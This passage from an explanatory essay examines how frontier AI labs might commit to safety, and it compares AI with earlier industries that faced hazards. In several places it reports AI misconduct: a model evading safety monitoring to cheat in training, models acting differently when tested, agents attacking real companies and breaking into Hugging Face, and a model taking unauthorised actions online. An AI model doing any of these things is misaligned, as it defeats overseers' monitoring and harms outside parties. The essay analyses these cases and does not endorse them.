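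Many people had understood the promise as firmer than this. Supporters often said that it bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post claims that Anthropic employees made this comparison to him more than a dozen times. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments.

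One compromise is to make the promise conditional on what others do. Anthropic's policy includes commitments to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This answers the objection about racing if someone can verify what rivals do. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has since April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

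### A fixed share of the budget

A lab can commit to funding safety research instead of limiting its development of AI. In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers argued in the journal Science that large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of publications on AI were about safety. The research has to start well before a launch, because problems such as checking the work of a system more capable than its checkers may take years to solve. A lab that sets aside part of its budget can also keep building models, so it gives rivals less of an advantage than it would by pausing.

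Whether a lab already spends a third of its research budget on safety depends on what counts as safety work. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on research, including $300 million on finding out why models misbehave, $600 million on protecting its computers, $900 million on filters and monitoring, and $1.2 billion on training models to follow instructions. If all four count, the lab already spends a third on safety and wouldn't need to change anything. If only the first counts, it spends about 3%.

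Real cases, such as Anthropic's repairs to its training environments, are just as hard to classify. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents protects outsiders and also lets the company run more agents.

One way to define safety work is to count only work that a lab would not do if it cared only about sales. Training a model to follow instructions would fail this test, because customers pay for it. A filter that blocks work with dangerous germs would probably pass. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account that such filters block so many legitimate biologists that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. But an auditor would have to guess what the lab would have done for money alone, and the lab would have an incentive to understate it.

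A share of spending is also a poor measure of results. Karnofsky warns that when staff consider a safety requirement unreasonable, they satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. A lab can also simply fail to provide the share it promised, as OpenAI reportedly did with computing power for its Superalignment team.

Supporters can answer that a rough figure is still useful if an outsider measures it the same way every year. It would show whether safety's share was rising or falling, which none of the labs' announcements in 2026 did. Computing power would need its own figure, since a well-funded safety team can still lack chips if other teams have booked them. Even an accurate share would be a limited measure, because a lab could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a model over its safety researchers' objections.

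### A promise to stop competing

A priority rule settles in advance which of two conflicting aims prevails. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, contains the most drastic example from any frontier lab. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but the Charter suggests as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

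This rule addresses the race between labs directly, and it is the only proposal that uses a competitor's resources to give the leader more time. If the lab that is behind stops competing and lends its staff and chips to the leader, the leader can spend longer on safety without being overtaken.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and by 2026 it was hard to see how it could. The Charter does not specify who decides whether a rival is careful enough, and each lab tends to think itself the most careful. Altman and Brockman admit that they do not know how careful other labs are, so it would be hard for them to vouch for one. OpenAI also welcomed customers to the "AGI era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and if it believes that its own product is AGI, no other lab can come close to building AGI first.

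The closest thing to a test of the Charter came in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors reportedly approached Amodei about merging the company with Anthropic, and he declined. There is no sign that they were applying the Charter, but the episode shows that a board that has lost confidence in its management may consider merging with a rival.

A better-drafted clause might specify a measurable trigger and an outside judge. It could also define assistance narrowly, for example as sharing safety research and lending chips for safety tests, which would raise fewer antitrust problems than a merger. But a chief executive who had raised billions of dollars to win the race would still have to concede to a competitor just when winning looked most valuable.

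Amodei has a looser priority rule. In his November essay, he says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or why Anthropic would notice if the belief were wrong. A weakness of both rules is that the company that has to stop also decides whether the condition for stopping has been met.

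### Leading by example

Amodei's main proposal is what he calls a race to the top, in which a company at the frontier shows that a responsible practice is possible and rivals copy it to attract staff, customers and good publicity. It does not require a lab to stop. He distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have told them.

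His account is plausible, but it is a chief executive's recollection and gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies. The public record offers better evidence. OpenAI and Google issued safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first, though governments were also asking for them at the time. In September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators almost at once. But companies that copy one another's promises may also copy the withdrawal of a promise, and Karnofsky openly hopes others will make changes like Anthropic's.

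Leading by example requires a company to make sacrifices. In October Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, challenged Amodei with a list of ways Anthropic looked like any other lab in a race, including its contracts for $500 billion of computing power and the weaker safety policy. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including the biology filters, the delay to Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, even through subsidiaries elsewhere. He regarded the contracts as ordinary business and defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

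Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's examples better. One was a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". This contradicts his November essay; according to a footnote there, the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. The difference matters because a lab that can set an example from second place has a weaker excuse for trying to be first.

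Mowshowitz makes this point in his reply. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. That might be a fair exchange if the best current practice were good enough, but he considers it woefully inadequate. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and safe AI is possible. His answer would show whether he would oppose a pause for the last two reasons alone.

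The AI Futures Project doubts that setting a good example can gain enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

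Lifland's group used its forecasting model to estimate how much several measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
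| Waiting 14 days, as Anthropic has begun to do | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The model estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues while the run is on hold. Lifland believes this estimate is slightly too low. So although six weeks looks long compared with a three-month lead, the delay can provide only a little of the time that the critics think safety needs.

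These numbers are forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei could also answer that the value of a six-week delay depends on whether rivals imitate it. No rival had announced a matching delay when Lifland wrote the next day, but that was too soon to expect one.

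This dispute stems from a disagreement about how risk falls as labs take more care. Karnofsky aims to reduce risk a little at a time, with the most safety possible for each unit of damage to the business. He rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless labs do dramatically better than anyone now plans. People who hold that view see little use in a slightly more careful leading lab, and think it may do harm by making the race look respectable.

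### Turning the lab over to safety research, or closing it

People who believe the danger is that great sometimes conclude that a frontier lab should leave the race. Some lab employees share this belief. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that no experiment could confirm, but few people would accept such odds from an airline, especially if its own engineers had estimated them.

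In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer works out what a responsible AI developer might aim for. His imaginary company, Magma, has three acceptable ways out of the dangerous period. It can build AI systems that it trusts to take over safety research from people, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or give up its place at the frontier, which he calls self-destruction.

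Clymer argues that Magma should build more capable models aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research, and only then move most of its effort to safety. A lab that followed this plan would look much like its competitors until the switch. By METR's figures, Anthropic may already have reached that point, depending on how much acceleration counts as meaningful. The plan's weakness is that the lab has to change direction just when its models have become most useful for staying ahead.

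Others want a frontier company to close now and announce that it is closing because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Labs often say that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing, but supporters of closure think this overlooks the effect of the announcement. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be giving up everything it had to support its warning, and politicians would find that harder to dismiss than an essay. Closing would also show the remaining labs that at least one competitor was willing to stop.

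One objection is that a lab that shuts down does no safety research, and that its engineers and chips would soon go to somebody less careful. Supporters reply that, instead of shutting down, the lab could spend its entire budget on safety research and coordination between labs until the money ran out. Its researchers could study existing models and negotiate access to newer ones at other labs.

Anthropic could sustain this for a while. Even with no income, it could pay for its cloud contracts for roughly four to five years from its cash and the proceeds of its share sale, but nothing would be left for salaries. In return, its safety researchers would have more computing power than any such group has had. The company could last longer by selling its existing models, which brought in most of its $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although customers would leave as rivals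 improved.

Nobody knows whether closing a lab would change government policy. Outsiders might read the closure as a business failure, especially if the lab was losing money or falling behind, so the signal would be clearest from a successful company with the most to lose. The events of 2026 are discouraging, because after AI agents attacked a real company and an engineer resigned in protest, the White House obtained only a voluntary accord with no limit on capabilities. A closure would be a much stronger signal than the attack or the resignation, but it is irreversible, and even its supporters doubt that it would bring regulation by itself. Conversion seems the better choice for a lab that accepts their premise, because it sends much of the same signal and keeps the staff together.

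### Critics who reject the aim

A more optimistic group thinks that AI becomes safe through use. In their view, companies release a model, millions of people discover its faults, and the company that fixes them first gains a competitive advantage. A lab that holds its models back learns less and leaves defenders without good tools. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* makes a version of this argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It reports that restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 led security researchers to switch to open models for their tests. Almost every other large AI company, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a letter in July supporting a permissive policy on such models, but Anthropic refused.

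Experience with ordinary software supports some of this, since outsiders often find flaws that the makers missed. But a company can learn from a release only about the dangers that users encounter. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Competition also puts pressure on a lab through its customers, but an escaped model could harm people who aren't customers of the lab that made it. And although a company can correct a model that runs on its own servers, it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

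Other critics believe that labs use talk of safety to hide an attempt to control the market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Strict rules cost a rich company relatively little and may keep out smaller ones, so a leading lab can profit from spreading fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the accusation but concludes that Amodei and his colleagues are sincere. He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried and that this makes matters worse, because a worried company that builds AI anyway makes it acceptable for everyone else to build it too.

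A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also gain from it, so the content of the rules is a better guide to the charge than the company's sincerity. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill gave Sacks's side some support, because it would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a defence by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino says the draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, and he promises to narrow the part about state law. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is evidence against the charge, because it gives up revenue that competitors can collect.

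A third group wants labs to address present harms. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that speculation about powerful future systems drew attention away from exploited workers, people whose work companies take without payment, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The American Conservative, whose politics are very different, complains that Anthropic neglects job losses and public worries about data centres. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators can measure them today. A company that believes it is preventing extinction may also find it easy to excuse smaller wrongs.

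The two sets of concerns overlap in practice. Incident reports, outside testing and liability for carelessness help both people a chatbot has harmed and people a future model might harm. Bengio and his co-authors included ethical use in their one-third partly for this reason. But staff and money are limited, and a lab whose governing purpose was to prevent catastrophe would by definition put other harms second when it had to choose.

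### The MisAnthropic Statement

Several of these camps jointly issued *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about. It says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

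According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the Statement. More than 80 people signed, including the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, both signed, as did authors and researchers who study AI's present harms.

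The evidence for the charges is uneven, but the accusation of racing is largely fair. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. A company that describes the same process as a danger to humanity and an advantage to shareholders is likely to draw this accusation. Twelve days after the Statement, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, which slows the cycle a little.

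Anthropic openly weakened its pledge to pause. It published the new policy with an announcement, and Karnofsky defended the change at length the same day.

Anthropic's record on lobbying is mixed. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) criticises the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Exame reports that Anthropic resisted bills including California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. It adds that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. In 2025 the company publicly supported California's SB 53, which requires labs to disclose their safety practices. Critics respond that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

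The signatories' variety makes the Statement striking but limits what anyone can infer from it. Soares wants international control of advanced chips and Verdon wants fewer obstacles to building AI, so they agree on very little besides Anthropic's inconsistency. The Statement contains no specific request to investors and no claim that any other lab is safer. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has criticised Anthropic, found the text too strong and did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations agreed privately but feared for their funding or relationships. The Center returned to the subject on 24 November in issue 86 of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), under a headline about Anthropic's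 "recklessness".

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Amodei had answered much of the substance a month earlier in his exchange with Calvin. He accepted that the company had made mistakes and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of its size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. In his essay of 30 November, he defends the same strategy and concedes that leading the field also speeds it up, which is close to the Statement's main charge. Amodei thinks the influence is worth the acceleration, but the signatories who fear superintelligence disagree.

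## Where the comparisons with other industries fail

Microsoft stopped work on Windows for two months, and American nuclear operators let rivals inspect their plants. Supporters of reorganising AI labs often cite such examples to suggest that AI companies could do something similar. The argument depends on why those efforts worked and whether the same causes operate in a frontier lab.

### What a comparison has to show

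The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes two related roles of an analogy, suggesting an idea and justifying a conclusion. Someone who learns that the Navy won't certify a submarine without complete records might think of requiring similar records for a training run. That is a sensible use of history, even if submarines and AI models have little else in common. But predicting that the records would make AI safer requires more evidence.

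The dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's principle that the feature two cases share must be causally connected, in the old case, to the result expected in the new one. There must also be no compelling reason to think the connection would fail in the new case. Microsoft and Anthropic both make software and both paused new features, but neither fact explains why Microsoft found so many flaws during its 2002 halt. It found them because they were in code that trained developers could search. A halt at an AI lab should work to the extent that the lab's faults are also somewhere its staff can search.

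### Seven historical cases and AI

The table compares features that plausibly affected how earlier efforts turned out. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Was the fault understood? | Was a repair known? | Was there a fixed deadline? | Could outsiders verify the repair? | Did rivals gain from delay? | Was there a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, by attacking the product | A little | No |
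| Year 2000 bug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, until the date arrived | A little | For banks and some others |
| CFCs | Disputed until 1988 | Substitutes were in development | Yes, by treaty | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes, before the treaty | Yes |
| Nuclear plants after 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by inspection | No | Yes |
| Chemical plants after Bhopal | Mostly | Often, at a cost | No | Partly, from emissions data | Yes | Not for many pollutants |
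| Airlines after 1996 | Mostly | Often | A ten-year target | Yes | A little | Yes |
| SUBSAFE | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, by separate Navy offices | No | The Navy itself |
| AI labs, 2026 | Partly: labs can trace some misconduct to faulty training, but not all | Yes for containment, only partly for alignment | No: there are forecasts but no date | Rarely: evaluators need an invitation, and labs can redact their findings | Yes: leading American labs are often only months apart | Weak: American rules require disclosure, not approval |

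In two of the historical cases, CFCs and chemicals, rivals could clearly gain from a company's caution. Governments removed that advantage for CFCs, and production in the richer countries ended. The chemical industry relied on its own code, and the companies that adopted it cut pollution no faster than others. AI labs are closer to the chemical companies, though they understand their technical fault less well. But seven cases are too few to show which of six features mattered most.

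SUBSAFE suggests that a complete explanation of a failure is not always necessary. The Navy never established exactly why Thresher sank, but it could list the parts that kept water out and demand evidence that each was sound. A lab can do much the same for the connections between a test environment and the internet, but nobody can yet list all the ways training might give a model bad habits.

### When the hazard is what customers buy

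Fixing buffer overruns in Windows or date errors in bank software took away nothing that customers wanted. In an AI agent, however, the same quality can be both useful and dangerous. Companies pay for agents that keep working on a hard problem and find ways around obstacles, and OpenAI's agents did just that when they broke into Hugging Face.

Restraining a model can therefore reduce a company's sales. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its models' progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

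A model can become more capable without behaving worse. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet in OpenAI's own test it never pursued the targets that the older model had pursued. Airliners also became much safer as they became more useful. But a more capable model can cause more damage when it misbehaves, so labs have to keep improving their models' conduct just to stop the risk from rising.

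### No agreed test that the work is finished

There is no test of a model's alignment equivalent to a Windows developer signing off a file, or a bank turning its computers' clocks forward to see whether they kept working. Anthropic's pretraining delay will last until the company is satisfied with its progress, and *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic also decides what counts as satisfactory.

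Air-crash investigators can identify what went wrong much more exactly than AI labs can. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, from the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes an official report that traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack at the root of one fan blade. The investigators took 20 pages just to summarise their technical analysis. A month after disclosing its three incidents, Anthropic still did not know whether its models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. It was rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal states to find out.

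This comparison is slightly unfair, since crash investigations often take a year or more. But metallurgists already know what a fatigue crack looks like, whereas AI researchers have no settled method for working out why a model did something.

Some industries use safety cases where there is no simple pass mark. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases were formally introduced in British nuclear power in 1965 and have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine-learning systems in cars. Engineers revise a safety case throughout a system's life. An AI lab could do the same, but its reviewers would still have to agree on what counts as good evidence of alignment.

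Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that no industry ever finishes making itself safe. They treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its staff, incentives and procedures, and point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A good score on an alignment test therefore cannot establish that a system is safe. They are right that work on safety never ends at nuclear plants either, but nuclear inspectors know what a well-run control room looks like, and inspectors of AI labs have no comparable standard.

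### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a pipe joint, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants better evaluations partly because powerful models may evade them. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on faulty environments repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in simulations so that it could cheat. A model like this might pass a test and then misbehave when it found no sign of monitoring.

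Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because it might be reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation. In the July incidents, some of Anthropic's models may have attacked real companies because they believed they were in an exercise. Testers need to know what the model believes about its situation, which is hard to establish.

Cars, like AI models, can behave differently under test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. AI labs can likewise monitor models in use, as OpenAI does. However, Volkswagen's engineers had written the deceptive software deliberately, so investigators could look for instructions in the code. A model can learn to behave differently under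 test without anybody intending it.

### AI speeds up both the hazard and the repair

AI models can help repair the systems they endanger, whereas CFCs did not help chemists find a substitute for CFCs. Mathur reports that Claude is helping Anthropic develop secure replacements for outside software. Models also speed up the research that makes their successors more capable. METR considered this the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress in 2026.

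How much AI speeds up safety work will depend partly on how easily people can check what it does. An engineer can test a model's fix for a security hole by trying the same attack again. To check whether the model has made another model more honest, the engineer has to rely on tests that either model might be able to fool. AI will therefore probably speed up security repairs more than alignment research, and a lab could mistake progress in security for progress in alignment.

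Amodei thinks better models also make a slowdown more worthwhile. He argues that models in 2023 were so limited that using extra time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have real misconduct to examine. This is a good reason to expect a month's delay to achieve more now than in 2023, though it does not show how many months the research needs.

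### How far alignment is ordinary engineering

The historical comparisons apply better to many of the faults that labs found in 2026. An open internet connection, an account with too much access and a training task that no model can solve honestly are ordinary engineering faults. Staff can look for them, repair them and check the result. Anthropic, for example, concluded that its hacking tests had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several. After its April freeze, Anthropic treated training environments much as the Navy treats repairs to a submarine. Environments had to meet an agreed specification, and reviewers had to recertify every repaired environment before a model could train in it again.

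Such repairs may also improve alignment. Anthropic has found that defective training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, especially when a model can cheat in them or cannot succeed without cheating. A stand-down that removes these environments could therefore make models behave better, even if nobody fully understands how training produces the misaligned behaviour.

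Amodei takes a broader version of this view. He argues that the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that careful work will be enough for much more powerful ones. But NDTV Profit reports that Amodei also wants to spend the extra time on alignment research, better testing and interpretability, which means examining what happens inside a model.

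One incident shows a limit of the engineering approach. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so engineers had no accidental opening to close. A monitor might have stopped the model, but only better alignment would have prevented it from trying. Anthropic does not believe cheating during training is the only cause of its models' alignment problems.

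Management failures are easier to compare across industries. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern, and learning from them doesn't require a new theory of AI. Kroll and colleagues also reject concern about hypothetical future AI, because they think it distracts from real systems. The disasters they cite don't justify this, since the same management failures can let through a new kind of hazard.

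### The industries that did not mobilise

Successful mobilisations are easier to find in the historical record than failed ones, because companies celebrate them and people who want to repeat them write about how they worked. Anyone who learns only from the remembered cases will overestimate how often mobilisation succeeds, a form of selection bias.

Suppose 100 companies stop work to deal with a hazard and 20 of them succeed. Historians write about 15 of the successes and five of the failures. A reader of those 20 accounts would think that 75% of such efforts succeed, when the true figure is 20%.

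Industries that never mobilised are even easier to overlook. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. The following year, lead poisoning killed workers at plants that made the additive. For decades the industry funded much of the research on leaded petrol and maintained that ordinary exposure was safe. The United States began to phase out the fuel only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

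Leading asbestos companies knew by the 1930s that the dust damaged workers' lungs. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote privately that the less anybody said about asbestos, the better off the companies would be. The companies kept selling it for decades. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits over asbestos.

Both industries resembled AI in that the harmful material was also what made the product useful. Their managers had plenty of warning and still resisted change. AI executives are much more open about the dangers of their products, but this openness does not guarantee that they will act when caution becomes expensive.

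Studying only disasters, as Kroll and colleagues mostly do, creates the opposite bias, because every warning that managers ignored looks important in hindsight.

### What other models add

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They identify several differences, including that private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Researchers also warn that there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can see how it would have gone under different policies. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful for showing what to avoid, and gives two examples directly relevant to current plans.

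The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concluded that it would be dangerous for an AI developer to leave safety work until just before it reached powerful AI, because ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. This is a serious objection to Joshua Clymer's plan, in which a lab races ahead and later moves most of its effort to safety.

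In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to a study that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Amodei may face the same suspicion, since he wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its supply of chips.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that engineers tried to contain the inherent weaknesses of early reactors by adding safety devices, and that disasters such as Chernobyl showed this was not enough. It therefore proposes that developers build alignment into the training that gives a model its intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the labs' emergency measures after July, which mostly added barriers and monitors. But American operators also made reactors more reliable without new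 designs in the two decades after Three Mile Island.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers to compare current AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator modelled on the FAA. He thinks the most powerful systems may later resemble weapons-usable nuclear materials and may then need stricter rules. Aviation is a good precedent for letting an agency keep a dangerous product off the market, but it gives less reason to expect the agency to identify dangerous models correctly, because aircraft engineers have much better tests of what will fail than AI developers do.

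The climate comparison is most useful for a hazard without a clear safe limit. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that every increase in warming does some additional harm, and that targets such as 1.5°C are rallying cries rather than natural boundaries. Most AI risks may grow just as gradually, although loss of human control could be an exception. Unlike warming, the danger from AI is not easy to measure.

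The essay also points out that clean technology spread once it became cheap. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when the essay was written, and companies with no interest in the climate now buy them to save money. According to the essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to have this advantage. That seems too pessimistic for some faults, because customers prefer an agent that does not fake its results, but it is probably right about safeguards that block legitimate work. The essay's advice to play a long game is less convincing now. Written soon after the 2023 call for a six-month pause, it placed the really serious risks in the middle and long run, but three years later AI agents were breaking into real companies.

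*Notes from the other existential risk*, written after the Hugging Face attack by someone who had spent most of their career on climate change, warns against expecting too much from a crisis. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to change on the scale of the problem. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric to argue that rapid change also needs a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. AI governance has plenty of ideas but no broad movement. But AI has only a handful of frontier labs, compared with billions of greenhouse gas emitters.

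According to the same essay, climate campaigners unfortunately treated adaptation to warming as giving up. AI companies can likewise prepare for dangerous models while trying to prevent them, as the partners in Project Glasswing did.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, is more hopeful that a crisis could lead to international rules. After Chernobyl, governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave them somewhere to negotiate. COVID-19 did much more harm but led to few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats, partly because governments disputed its origins and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, and suitable institutions already exist.

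Its detailed evidence comes from only three crises, chosen for their variety, so these conditions are more useful for planning than for forecasting. The Hugging Face attack met few of them. Investigators could establish much of what happened, but the direct harm fell mainly on one company, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. So even a much worse incident might not produce a treaty unless governments build the institutions first. The United States and China have made a small start by agreeing to set up an incident hotline.
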